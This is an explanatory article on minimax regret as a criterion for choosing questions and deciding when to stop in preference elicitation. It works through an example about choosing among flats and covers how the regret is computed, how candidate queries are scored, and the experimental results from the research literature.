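# Choosing questions and deciding when to stop in preference elicitation by minimax regret

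## What does maximum regret measure when a user's preferences are only partly known?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, so that someone else, often a computer program, can choose well for them. The program may suggest a rental car, configure a product from a catalogue of parts or help a patient weigh treatments. Decision analysts and computer scientists usually represent a person's wants as a utility function, which gives every option x a numerical score u(x), higher for options the person prefers. A program that had the whole function would pick the available option with the highest score.

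Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when the program has only part of the person's utility function. For each option, the program works out the most the person could lose by choosing it instead of the best option, given what they have said so far. It then picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The program can also use this number to choose questions and to decide when further questions are no longer worth asking.

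### Why a system rarely needs the whole utility function

Eliciting all of a user's preferences takes a lot of effort, partly because people find it hard to put numbers on outcomes, as *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) notes, and partly because there are so many numbers to ask for. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 62 billion possible configurations, far too many for anyone to score one at a time. If a car's score is a sum of smaller scores, each depending on at most five features, there are only 435 unknown numbers, but that is still a lot to ask a user for.

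Preferences are easier to elicit under stronger assumptions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) aim to learn how people trade off the goals of a transplant system, such as survival after surgery, deaths on the waiting list and equity. They assume a linear utility function (a weighted sum of the goals), so only the weights are unknown. Their method still takes roughly 40 questions per participant on average. They also prove that if we assume only that doing better on a goal never lowers utility, finding the best outcome for just two people can require them to exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

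Much of this effort is unnecessary if the aim is one good decision. Scores for configurations that nobody can build or rent have no direct bearing on the choice, and neither do fine distinctions among options already known to be worse than another. Boutilier and colleagues add that the questions needed to move from a nearly optimal choice to a provably optimal one may take more effort from the person than the improvement is worth. To stop early for this reason, a system needs a way to measure how far from optimal its current choice might be.

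### Pairwise regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Let U be the feasible utility set, which contains every utility function consistent with what the person has said so far. U may be very large at the start. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, begin with only the convention that each outcome's utility lies between 0 and 1. Each answer removes some functions from U.

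Suppose the system recommends x when it could have recommended y. The pairwise maximum regret of x against y is the most that y could be better than x under any function in U:

PMR(x, y) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)]

The maximum regret of x is its pairwise maximum regret against whichever available option makes that number largest:

MR(x) = max over available y of PMR(x, y)

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any available option achieves:

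MMR(U) = min over available x of MR(x)

The option that achieves this minimum is the current solution, which the system would recommend if it had to stop now. Its witness is the rival option and the utility function favouring that rival that together produce the current solution's maximum regret.

The calculation is often pictured as a game against an adversary. The system names an option. The adversary then picks a utility function in U for the person and a rival option, to maximize how much more utility the rival gives than the system's option. The rival must be the best available option under that function, since any worse option would make the gap smaller.

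The definitions imply that the person's true regret, the loss they actually suffer, cannot exceed MR(x) as long as their actual utility function is in U. They also imply, as Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010) point out in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, that MR(x) is zero exactly when x is the best option under every function in U. A system can therefore prove that a recommendation is optimal even when it still doesn't know many things about the person.

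The definitions need scores, not just a ranking. A complete ranking would be enough to pick the best option. But if the ranking is incomplete and y might be preferred to x, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the difference is trivial or large, so we can't judge whether another question is worth asking. Maximum regret is in the same units as utility, so it is a sum of money when utility is the amount a customer would pay.

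### Three flats

Take a person looking for somewhere to live, and a system that scores each flat on quiet and on closeness to work. Three flats are available: A scores 10 for quiet and 2 for closeness, B scores 7 and 7, and C scores 1 and 9. The person's utility for a flat is

w · quiet + (1 − w) · closeness

where w is the weight the person puts on quiet. The person has said nothing yet, so w can be anything from 0 to 1, and U contains one utility function for each value of w.

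Substituting the scores gives u(A) = 2 + 8w, u(B) = 7 and u(C) = 9 − 8w. The difference between any two of these changes linearly with w, so it is largest either at w = 0, where only closeness matters, or at w = 1, where only quiet matters. The table gives the pairwise maximum regret of recommending the flat in each row instead of the flat in each column, with the weight that produces it.

| Recommended flat | Against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
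|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 0 | 5 (w = 0) | 7 (w = 0) | 7 |
| B (7, 7) | 3 (w = 1) | 0 | 2 (w = 0) | 3 |
| C (1, 9) | 9 (w = 1) | 6 (w = 1) | 0 | 9 |

MR(A) = 7, MR(B) = 3 and MR(C) = 9, so minimax regret is 3 and flat B is the current solution. Its witness is flat A at w = 1. A person who cared only about quiet would score A at 10 and B at 7, and so would be 3 points worse off in B than in A.

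B is the best flat only for weights between 1/4 and 5/8. C is better below that range, and A is better above it. The system does not need to know the exact weight. If it learned only that w lies between 1/4 and 5/8, the maximum regret of B would be zero and it could stop asking questions.

The maximin rule instead picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. It also chooses B here, because B never scores below 7, while A can fall to 2 and C to 1. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the two rules agree only in special cases, because maximin is based on the worst outcome and minimax regret is based on the shortfall from the best outcome achievable in the same circumstances.

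### Whose regret, and is the rule defensible?

The criterion comes from statistics, where Leonard Savage gave it its modern form but never fully endorsed it. In his setting, a person must act without knowing the true state of the world, and the criterion concerns the gap between what the act yields and what the best act would have yielded in that state. Savage calls this gap "loss" in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). Others had already called it "regret", but he found that word "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the person eventually finds out about the loss.

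Savage measured acts against the best alternative because judging them only by their worst result can lead a person to disregard evidence. Suppose someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one means losing 1 unit of utility. Keeping the old one gains 1 if it is sound and causes an injury that loses 10 if it is not. Savage thought it absurd that a person who guards only against the worst result would throw the old ladder away, however many free tests suggested that it was sound.

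Savage also wrote that a "categorical defense" of his own version of the minimax rule was out of the question, and he offered a bet to show why. Someone in the 1950s proposes an even-money wager that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under the minimax rule, a person should toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anybody would have thought it sound to bet against obsolescence. Savage's limited case for the rule covers situations in which the minimax loss is small and the possible losses from rival acts are serious. In those situations, a person can tell an adviser who favours another act that they can lose at most this small amount, and that the adviser cannot promise the same. In the 1971 preface to the later edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

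Part of that limited case applies well to elicitation. Savage thought that small minimax losses were common in practice because observations are often cheap compared with what is at stake. Questions to the user play the same role as observations, so a system that keeps asking until minimax regret is small moves toward the kind of situation where Savage found the rule acceptable. The bet on engines remains a fair warning against stopping while minimax regret is still large.

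In Savage's problems, people know their own utilities but are unsure about the world, whereas in preference elicitation the system has the facts about each option but not the user's exact utilities. Regret is calculated the same way, with utility functions in place of states of the world. This approach was fairly new when Wang and Boutilier wrote, and they knew of no earlier use of minimax regret for imprecisely known utilities in the decision-analysis literature. Boutilier and colleagues state that the regret they compute concerns their "decision system's uncertainty" about the user. It does not measure how the user feels afterwards, which is the subject of a separate theory of choice in which people anticipate regret and rejoicing. The tenant of flat B may be content and never learn that A would have suited them better, but the system's maximum regret would still be 3.

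Some critics find the rule too cautious and would rather put probabilities on the possible utility functions, though maximum regret is still an upper bound on the expected loss whatever those probabilities are. Another objection applies fully in this setting too. Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones. Suppose a fourth flat, D, becomes available far out in the country, with 15 for quiet and 0 for closeness. A person who cared only about quiet would now be 8 points worse off in B than in D, so MR(B) rises from 3 to 8. MR(A) stays at 7, because A's worst case is still a person who cares only about closeness and would prefer C. MR(C) becomes 14 and MR(D) is 9. The system now recommends A instead of B, even though it has learned nothing new about the user's preferences and does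 not recommend D.

The switch is defensible, because regret is a shortfall from the best available option, and D gave a lover of quiet a better option. But a regret guarantee therefore holds only for the set of options for which the system computed it, which is a drawback when the options keep changing. Zilberstein and colleagues expect the achievable outcomes of transplant policy to shift with the patient population, the supply of donors and clinical practice, so they learn a whole utility function that can be applied to whatever policies become feasible later. For a person choosing one flat from a fixed list, the shorter interview is the better choice.

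### Two kinds of question

A bound query is a yes-or-no question about whether a utility value lies above a given number, such as "Is u(x) greater than 0.6?" Few people could answer that directly, but people are usually better at comparing things. The standard gamble, an old method from decision analysis, turns the question into a comparison. The analyst assigns utility 1 to a best outcome and utility 0 to a worst outcome, then asks whether the person would rather have x for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4. For someone who judges gambles by their expected utility, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so choosing x means that u(x) is above 0.6, and choosing the gamble means that it is not.

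The same method works in the flats example, where the unknown number is the weight w. The person chooses between a flat that scores 10 for quiet and 0 for closeness, and a gamble that gives a flat scoring 10 on both with probability q and a flat scoring 0 on both with probability 1 − q. The certain flat has utility 10w and the gamble has utility 10q, so a preference for the certain flat means that w is greater than q. None of these flats needs to exist, and the two in the gamble serve only to fix the scale.

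Each answer to a bound query raises the lower limit or reduces the upper limit on one number and changes nothing else. So if U began as a separate interval for each unknown, it keeps that form however many questions follow. A person who is close to indifferent may say "I don't know", and Boutilier and colleagues suggest using that answer too, by requiring the two utilities to be close. Where a utility is a sum of smaller scores, the system may also need a few extra questions to put those scores on a common scale, unless they are already amounts of money.

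In a comparison query, which is more direct, the system asks the user which of two options they prefer. If the user picks x over y, the system keeps only the utility functions with u(x) at least as large as u(y). With linear utilities this is a linear constraint that usually involves several weights, so U no longer consists of a separate interval for each weight. The flats have a single weight, so a comparison cuts the range of w in two. Someone who prefers A to C must have 2 + 8w ≥ 9 − 8w, so w is at least 7/16.

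### The loop, and why minimax regret never rises

Elicitation by minimax regret repeats a short cycle:

1. Compute the minimax regret of U, along with the current solution and its witness.
2. If minimax regret is below the tolerance τ, a level fixed in advance, recommend the current solution and stop.
3. Otherwise ask a question, remove from U every utility function that contradicts the answer, and go back to step 1.

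Boutilier and colleagues assume that people can and do answer such questions correctly. Under that assumption, it is safe to keep asking because an answer never increases minimax regret. An answer can only remove functions from U, so the largest possible advantage of y over x cannot grow for any pair of options. Since no pairwise regret grows, no option's maximum regret grows, and neither does the smallest of these maximums, which is minimax regret. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) state the same result in *RIGA* for costs to be minimised. The result depends on keeping the list of options fixed. Adding the fourth flat raised minimax regret from 3 to 7 without any new answer.

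A truthful answer may not lower minimax regret, however. Suppose the system asks whether w is above 0.1 and the person says yes. The witness against B is flat A at w = 1, and w = 1 is still possible, so MR(B) remains 3. The maximum regret of A falls only to 5.4 and that of C does not change, so minimax regret is still 3.

Now suppose the first question had been whether the person prefers A or C, and the answer was A. Then the weight must lie between 7/16 and 1. This rules out the people who would have been most disappointed with A, those who care mostly about closeness, so MR(A) drops from 7 to 1.5. MR(B) is still 3 and MR(C) is still 9, so minimax regret halves and A replaces B as the current solution.

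True regret can rise even though minimax regret has fallen. Suppose the person's real weight is 0.45, which the system cannot see. They score A at 5.6, B at 7 and C at 5.4, so they did prefer A to C, as they said, but B suits them best. Before the question, the system would have given them B, with a true regret of zero. After it, the system would give them A, with a true regret of 1.4, although minimax regret has fallen from 3 to 1.5. One more question corrects this. Asked to choose between A and B, the person picks B, which confines w to the range from 7/16 to 5/8. B is the best flat everywhere in that range, so minimax regret is zero.

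## How is the option with the least maximum regret computed?

Each answer changes U, so the system must find the current solution and its witness again before it can ask another question or stop, while the person waits. Boutilier and colleagues put the tolerable wait at about five seconds for some applications, five minutes for others and possibly several hours when the stakes are very high. The calculation takes a few subtractions for three flats, but it is a hard optimization problem for a product with dozens of features. How hard it is depends partly on the form of the person's answers.

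### A short list of options

Suppose the options can be listed and each option's utility is a weighted sum of unknown numbers, as with the flats. Answers to bound queries and comparison queries are then linear constraints on those numbers, and PMR(x, y) is the largest value of a linear function under those constraints. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Wang and Boutilier solve one for each ordered pair of options, because PMR(x, y) usually differs from PMR(y, x). Their options are decisions with uncertain results, such as courses of medical treatment. If the probabilities of the results are known, expected utility is still a weighted sum of the unknown utilities, so the same linear programs apply.

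Three flats make only 6 ordered pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, used a database of 186 rental apartments, which makes 34,410 pairs. They suggest testing each candidate against a small set of rivals first, and adding another rival only when it gives the candidate a higher regret. In practice, the work then grows in proportion to the length of the list.

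Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021), in *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation*, use two further ways to reduce computation. The first is to drop any option if some rival does at least as well as it under every function in U and better under at least one. The second is to replace the linear programs with a check of U's corner points. An option's maximum regret always occurs at a corner, because the best rival's utility minus the option's own is a convex function of the weights. When the flat-hunter has said that they prefer A to C, the weight on quiet lies between 7/16 and 1. Flat C ties with A at 7/16 and loses to it everywhere else, so C drops out. At 7/16, A scores 5.5 and B scores 7. At 1, A scores 10 and B still scores 7. The maximum regrets are therefore 1.5 for A and 3 for B, the same as before, and the system has solved no linear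 programs. Toffano and colleagues use corner points for a harder task, in which the system chooses a set of options to show and the person picks a favourite. Together with a way of ruling out many sets at once, this made their method far faster than earlier ones.

### Separate bounds on each utility

If the system knows only a separate interval for each option's utility, it does not need linear programs either. An adversary can put the rival at the top of its interval and the recommended option at the bottom of its own, so for two different options

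PMR(x, y) = upper bound on u(y) − lower bound on u(x)

An option's maximum regret is the highest upper bound among its rivals minus its own lower bound. For example, if the utilities of three houses lie between 60 and 85, between 50 and 100, and between 40 and 70, their maximum regrets are 100 − 60 = 40, 85 − 50 = 35 and 100 − 40 = 60. The system recommends the second house, which has the smallest maximum regret. Maximin would recommend the first, which has the highest lower bound.

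### Billions of configurations

For the 62 billion rental cars, the system needs intervals only for the smaller scores that add up to each car's utility. Boutilier and colleagues call each part of that sum a factor. A factor covers a few features that can interact, so in their real-estate problem one factor can express that a pool requires a large yard and a fence. That problem has 20 features and 47,775,744 possible houses. Its 29 factors each cover at most three features and contain 160 unknown scores in total. A lower and an upper bound on each score makes 320 bounds, compared with nearly 100 million if each house had its own pair.

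The system can then compute pairwise regret factor by factor. Where x and y have the same features in a factor, the same unknown score appears in both totals and cancels. Where they differ, the factor contributes the upper bound of y's score minus the lower bound of x's score. Suppose two houses have identical bedrooms and garages, together worth between 50 and 90. One has a small yard worth between 10 and 20, and the other has a large yard with a pool, worth between 15 and 40. If the system recommends the house with the small yard, the person loses at most 40 − 10 = 30. If the system added up the bounds for each house before subtracting, it would overestimate this loss as 130 − 60 = 70.

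The system finds the worst rival to a given option by solving an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables are 0 or 1 and record which features the rival has. Constraints exclude impossible products, such as a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine. The program's size depends on the number of scores and product rules, so it stays manageable even with billions of configurations.

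Finding the option with the least maximum regret is harder, because the system must minimize a quantity that is itself a maximum over rivals. It can use a single integer program that finds the smallest number M such that some option has regret of at most M against every rival. But this program needs one constraint for each rival, and there could be billions of them.

### Constraint generation

Usually only a few of those constraints affect the answer. Constraint generation, a common technique in operations research, adds them one at a time:

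1. Start a list of rivals with any one feasible option.
2. Solve the master problem, which is the integer program for M with only the listed rivals. Call the option it gives x\* and its regret m\*. This is the minimax regret against a restricted adversary, who may use only rivals on the list.
3. Search all feasible options for the worst rival to x\*. Call the regret it causes r\*, which is the maximum regret of x\*.
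4. If r\* is greater than m\*, add that rival to the list and return to step 2. If the two are equal, stop. The current solution is x\*, its witness is the rival from step 3, and minimax regret is m\*.

The example calculation below uses the four flats, including the remote flat D, with flat B first in the list.

| Round | Rivals on the list | x\* | m\* | Worst rival overall | r\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
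| 1 | B | B | 0 | D | 8 |
| 2 | B, D | A | 5 | C | 7 |
| 3 | B, D, C | A | 7 | C | 7 |

The procedure always ends, because each unsuccessful round adds a new rival and there are finitely many rivals. In the worst case, it could add all of them.

Complexity theory suggests that no exact method can avoid this kind of growth in general. An ordinary integer program of moderate size can express whether some option meets a set of conditions. Minimax regret instead requires deciding whether some option exists that no rival can beat by more than a given amount under any utility function in U. *Linear Objective Problems* (Grüne, Orlin and Wulf, 2026) proves that, when each unknown number has its own interval, this question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ for a broad family of underlying problems. Most complexity theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ to be harder than NP. The family includes packing a knapsack and satisfying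 a set of logical rules, and product configuration can involve arbitrary logical rules. Unless the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong, these regret problems have no compact integer program, which explains why exact methods use formulations of exponential size.

This result concerns the worst case, and some problems have structure that makes them easier. Boutilier and colleagues also describe a compact formulation that eliminates features one by one and stays small when the factors and product rules overlap little. They found that constraint generation is usually much faster in practice, though it lacks the same worst-case guarantee. Maximin takes less computation because it doesn't compare options with rivals. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports the same difference in computation for the reward functions of agents that make decisions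 in sequence.

### Stopping the calculation early

A system can stop constraint generation after any round and still have bounds on minimax regret. The value m\* is a lower bound because it accounts for only some of the rivals, and adding more can never reduce maximum regret. The value r\* is an upper bound because the person would lose at most r\* if the system recommended x\*. After two rounds with the flats, the bounds are 5 and 7, and x\* is already the flat with the least maximum regret.

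Only r\* is an upper limit on how much the person could lose by taking the current option. In the first round m\* is 0, yet choosing flat B could leave the person 8 points worse off than choosing another flat. A system that stops asking questions when regret falls below the tolerance τ should therefore compare τ with r\*. If time runs out after step 2, the system must still calculate the maximum regret of the option it has. Since r\* can rise from one round to the next, it also makes sense to keep the option with the lowest r\* so far.

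Boutilier and colleagues report that, in one version of the car-rental problem, the system generated the first ten constraints in 1.7 seconds, the first twenty in 4.6 and the first thirty in 8.9. It reached the exact answer after 57 constraints and 24.62 seconds. The early constraints raised the lower bound most and were the quickest to compute, because the master problem was still small.

Two shortcuts reduce the wait further. Until the last round, the master problem only has to find an option that reveals a new damaging rival, so the solver can stop before it finds the best one. In that case, m\* is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The system can also start each calculation with the constraints from the previous question, since one answer usually changes the problem only a little. In simulated interviews about rental cars, an exact calculation took 83 seconds per question on average,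 but limiting it to five seconds had almost no effect on the number of questions needed.

### Computing times in 2006

Boutilier and colleagues ran their experiments on 3.0 GHz PCs with CPLEX 9.0, a commercial solver, starting from bounds they chose by hand. The car-rental problem took 15 seconds and 63 constraints, and the much smaller real-estate problem took 0.48 seconds and 7 constraints. In an earlier version of the work, *Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues reported 40 seconds and 2 seconds, with 7 constraints for each problem. These times are a poor guide to how long present-day computers and solvers would take. The constraint counts are more informative, though the difference between 7 and 63 for the same cars suggests that they vary a lot with the details of the problem.

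In random problems, the computation used an average of 7 out of 278,864 constraints with 10 features, and 47 out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶ with 30 features. Running time still grew exponentially with the number of features, but it fell exponentially as the bounds tightened, because some configurations then became clearly better than the rest. The longest waits therefore tend to come at the start of an interview, when the bounds are loosest. Braziunas and Boutilier later modelled the car-rental problem with 13 factors and 378 unknown numbers, and each recalculation took about a second.

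### When comparisons link the utilities

Subtracting one bound from another gives the correct pairwise maximum regret only if the adversary can choose each utility independently, which is no longer true after a comparison query. Suppose two houses each have a utility between 200 and 300, and the person says they prefer the first. Both intervals stay the same, so subtraction still gives the first house a pairwise maximum regret of 100 against the second. But given that answer, the second house cannot be better, so the correct value is 0.

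The adversary must now choose the rival and a utility function together. The search for the worst rival then contains products of an unknown score and a 0–1 variable, which a linear solver cannot handle directly. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, Y, which can be no larger than the score and no larger than the score's upper limit multiplied by the 0–1 variable. Y must therefore be 0 when the 0–1 variable is 0, and the maximization pushes Y up to the score when the 0–1 variable is 1. This makes the problem an ordinary integer program again, though a larger one.

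Constraint generation must now add a utility function along with each rival. U contains infinitely many utility functions, but regret is again greatest at its corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features, as Boutilier and colleagues note in their 2010 paper on features that users define for themselves, such as whether a car is "safe". They therefore generate utility functions only as needed.

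The choice of questions can prevent some of this extra work. Braziunas and Boutilier split each factor's score into a weight, for how much the factor matters overall, and a local value between 0 and 1 for each combination of its features. Both are unknown, so the utility formula multiplies unknowns together, and comparing two whole products can produce a constraint that involves values from several factors. Their local comparison queries ask about the features in one factor while related features stay at fixed reference levels, so each answer constrains only that factor's local values. The system can then compute the largest local regrets in advance with small linear programs and treat them as constants, which leaves only the weights unknown. It still needs some questions about whole products to learn about the weights. Local questions are also easier to answer, since people have trouble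 considering more than five or six features at a time.

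## Can a system calculate in advance how much a question will cut regret?

When minimax regret is still above the tolerance, the system would ideally ask the question that cuts it most. It can't know in advance how much a question will cut regret, because that depends on the answer, but it can calculate what minimax regret would be after each possible answer and compare questions on that basis. Wang and Boutilier showed how to do this for bound queries. Their method is myopic, meaning it scores each question by its immediate effect and ignores later questions.

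### Regret after "yes" and after "no"

In the flats example, the system can ask whether w, the person's weight on quiet, is above some number q. A "yes" means w is between q and 1, and a "no" means it is between 0 and q. Minimax regret is 3 before the question, and the table shows what it would be after each answer.

| q | Minimax regret after "yes" | Minimax regret after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
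| 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7/16 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5/8 | 0 | 2 |
| 7/8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both columns change linearly between adjacent rows. Raising q never increases the regret after "yes", because a "yes" to a higher number gives the system more information, and it never reduces the regret after "no", because a "no" to a higher number gives less.

Wang and Boutilier prove that this pattern holds whenever U consists of a separate interval for each unknown utility. Their options are decisions with uncertain outcomes, and each question asks whether the utility of one outcome is above a number l. The proof for a "no" has three steps:

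1. Suppose the system learned that the utility was exactly l. To make a rival y look as good as possible against x, the adversary sets every other utility to one end of its interval, and those choices do not depend on l. PMR(x, y) is then a constant plus l times the difference between the probability that y leads to this outcome and the probability that x does. That is a straight line in l.
2. A "no" reveals only that the utility is at most l. If the line slopes upward, the adversary sets the utility to l and the regret follows the line. If the line slopes downward, the adversary uses the lowest value in the interval, so the regret is the same for every l.
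3. MR(x) is the highest of these lines, and minimax regret is the lowest MR(x). The highest or lowest of several lines that never fall is a function that never falls either, and it still consists of straight pieces.

The argument for "yes" is symmetric. The result is useful because l can be any number in an interval, so there are infinitely many possible questions. The straight pieces still let the system find the best l with a finite amount of arithmetic.

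### Three ways to score a question

The system now has two numbers for each question, the regret after "yes" and the regret after "no", and it needs one number to rank questions by. Wang and Boutilier compare three:

- **Maximin improvement** is current minimax regret minus the larger of the two numbers. It is the cut that the question guarantees even if the less helpful answer comes back.
- **Average improvement** is current minimax regret minus the plain average of the two numbers.
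- **Expected improvement** weights each number by the probability of that answer. Wang and Boutilier assume that every value in the interval is equally likely, so the probability of "yes" is the share of the interval that lies above l.

The best question depends on the score used, even with only three flats. Maximin improvement is greatest at q = 7/16, where the two columns of the table meet and the question guarantees a cut of 1.5. Average improvement is 2 for any q from 5/8 to 7/8. Expected improvement is greatest at q = 5/8. If all weights are equally likely, there is a 3/8 chance that the answer is "yes" and regret falls to 0, and a 5/8 chance that it is "no" and regret falls to 2, so the expected cut is 1.75.

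Since the flats example has only one unknown weight, asking about 7/16 is the same as asking whether the person prefers A or C, and asking about 5/8 is the same as asking whether they prefer A or B.

The better question depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.8, "A or C?" always ends the interview, because either answer leaves regret at 1.5. "A or B?" ends it only if the person says A, because the answer B leaves regret at 2. But if the system must continue until regret is zero, "A or C?" always requires a second question. "A or B?" requires one only if the person says B, and then "B or C?" brings regret to zero. So the question that guarantees the lowest regret after one answer can make the interview longer.

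All three scores take little computation if the options fit in a list. The best point for maximin improvement is where the "yes" and "no" curves cross, and the best point for average improvement is a corner of one of those curves. For expected improvement, the score between two corners is a quadratic function of l, whose peak has a simple formula. The work grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and, at worst, to the square of the number of options. The scores take much more computation for a catalogue with billions of configurations, but the halving strategy and the current-solution strategy avoid most of it.

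### How a score can stall

A person is choosing among a Thai, a Greek and a Mexican restaurant. The system knows only that each restaurant's utility is between 0 and 1 and that the three utilities are independent. Whichever restaurant it recommends could be worth 0 while another is worth 1, so minimax regret is 1.

Suppose the system asks whether the utility of the Thai restaurant is above l. After a "yes", the Thai restaurant is worth at least l and no rival is worth more than 1, so regret falls to 1 − l. After a "no", the Greek restaurant could still be worth 0 and the Mexican 1, or the other way round, and the Thai restaurant could also be worth 0, so regret is still 1. The same is true of questions about the other two restaurants.

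Every bound query therefore has an answer that leaves regret at 1, so its maximin improvement is 0. A system that stops when no question has a positive score would stop here without having learned anything.

The average improvement is l/2, which is greatest when l = 1. The system would therefore ask whether the Thai restaurant's utility is above 1. Utility can't exceed 1 by definition, so the answer must be "no". That answer rules nothing out, so the same question scores best again.

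Expected improvement avoids both problems. A "yes" has probability 1 − l and a gain of l, so the expected gain is l(1 − l), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at l = 0.5. Wang and Boutilier prove that as long as minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the best such question lowers regret.

The restaurant example also shows that a myopic score can undervalue a question whose answer makes a later question more useful. If the answer to "Is the Thai restaurant above 0.5?" is "no", regret is still 1. The system can then ask whether the Greek restaurant is above 0.5. If it is, the system can recommend it with a maximum regret of 0.5. If it is not, the system can recommend the Mexican restaurant with the same maximum regret, because neither rival can be worth more than 0.5. Two questions therefore guarantee a regret of 0.5 or less,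 although no single question guarantees any improvement.

### Tests with simulated bidders and travellers

Wang and Boutilier tested the scores in simulated auctions. An agent bids low, medium or high for each of several goods sold at the same time. With three goods, there are 27 combinations of bids, and the person can end up with any of 8 bundles. The agent does not know the utilities of these bundles. They generated 40 random utility functions, let each simulated user truthfully answer up to 40 questions, and recorded both minimax regret and true regret. Utilities ranged from 0 to 1.

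Expected improvement did best by a wide margin. Average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. True regret fell faster, to under 0.1 after 5 questions and almost to zero within 20, so the recommendations were good well before minimax regret was low enough to guarantee it.

Maximin improvement stalled within five questions in every run, when its average minimax regret was 0.8 and its true regret was 0.3. Average improvement often stalled too, and its minimax regret was still 0.18 after 40 questions. In the three-good auctions it did worse than asking questions at random. In a larger version, with four goods, 81 combinations of bids and 16 bundles, it did better than random questions but worse than expected improvement.

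The second test was a choice among 20 flights between two cities. The unknown utilities covered 64 possible outcomes, which combined delays, missed connections, the length of the trip to the hotel and the risk of losing the room. For trips from Toronto to San Francisco, expected improvement again easily outperformed random questions.

In these tests, the users' utilities came from the same uniform distribution that the expected score assumes, which may have made the score look better than it is. Wang and Boutilier therefore also drew users from a sharply peaked distribution. When the system had a rough approximation of that distribution, true regret reached zero within four questions in every run. When it wrongly assumed a uniform distribution, regret still fell very quickly.

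The system uses the probabilities only to choose questions, and it still evaluates its recommendation by maximum regret. A bad guess about the distribution can lead the system to ask extra questions, but it can't invalidate the guarantee.

### Showing several options and asking for a favourite

Many recommender systems show a few products at once. A choice query asks the person to pick their favourite from a set of k options, and a comparison query is a choice query with k = 2. The set should contain something good for the person, who might simply take one of the options. It should also be informative, because the system might use their pick to learn about their preferences.

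Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that there is none under the minimax regret criterion. They first extend maximum regret from a single option to a set S:

SMR(S) = max over u in U and available y of [u(y) − max over x in S of u(x)]

The setwise maximum regret of a set of options S is the most that a person could lose by having to choose from S instead of from everything available. The adversary fixes the person's utility function before the person picks, so the person always gets the option in S that is best for them. The value of S as a question is the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer, and maximin improvement is based on this quantity. Lower is better for both measures.

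The next table gives both numbers for the flats.

| Flats shown | Setwise maximum regret | Minimax regret after the least helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 |

If the system shows A and C, the worst case is a person with w = 7/16, who scores both at 5.5 but B at 7, a regret of 1.5. If it uses the same pair as a question, either answer also leaves regret at 1.5. The flat option B is the best single recommendation, but it is not in the best pair. A and C are each risky alone, with maximum regrets of 7 and 9, but together they suit people at both ends of the range.

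The theorem says that, for any set size, the set with the smallest setwise maximum regret is also a myopically best choice query of that size, and that its two values are equal. The proof works by turning questions into recommendations:

1. A set is at least as good as a question as it is as a recommendation. If the person picks x from S and the system simply gives them x, they lose at most SMR(S). The system may now be able to recommend something better than x, so the regret that remains can only be the same or lower.
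2. Every question leads to a recommendation set that is at least as good. For each possible answer, take the option that the system would recommend after hearing it, and put these options together in a new set T. Whatever the person's utility function is, they would have given some answer to the original question, and the option for that answer would have cost them no more than the regret after the least helpful answer. That option is in T, and the person is free to pick an even better one.
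3. Now suppose S\* is the best recommendation set but some other question leaves less regret in the worst case. By step 2, that question leads to a recommendation set with a smaller setwise maximum regret than S\*, which is a contradiction.

A good question, however, can be a poor recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five items in which the best pair leaves a regret of 0.07 whether it is used as a question or as a recommendation. Another pair works equally well as a question, but a person who had to choose from it could have a regret of 0.5.

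The proof doesn't depend on the form of the utility function, but it assumes that people pick their true favourite and covers only one question at a time. The theorem also has the same weakness as maximin improvement. For the three restaurants, every pair has a setwise maximum regret of 1, because the restaurant left out could be worth 1 while both of the others are worth 0. No comparison query can guarantee an improvement in this case, and the theorem doesn't help in choosing one.

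### Finding the best set

The theorem makes the search for a good question easier. To rate a set S as a question, the system must recompute minimax regret for every answer, finding a new best option each time. Rating S as a recommendation requires only the maximum regret of each x in S, calculated over the utility functions under which the person would pick x. But there are still many sets to rate. Viappiani and Boutilier's exact method took 19 seconds to find the best pair among 81 items and 277 seconds among 506 houses in Boston, which is too slow for a conversation.

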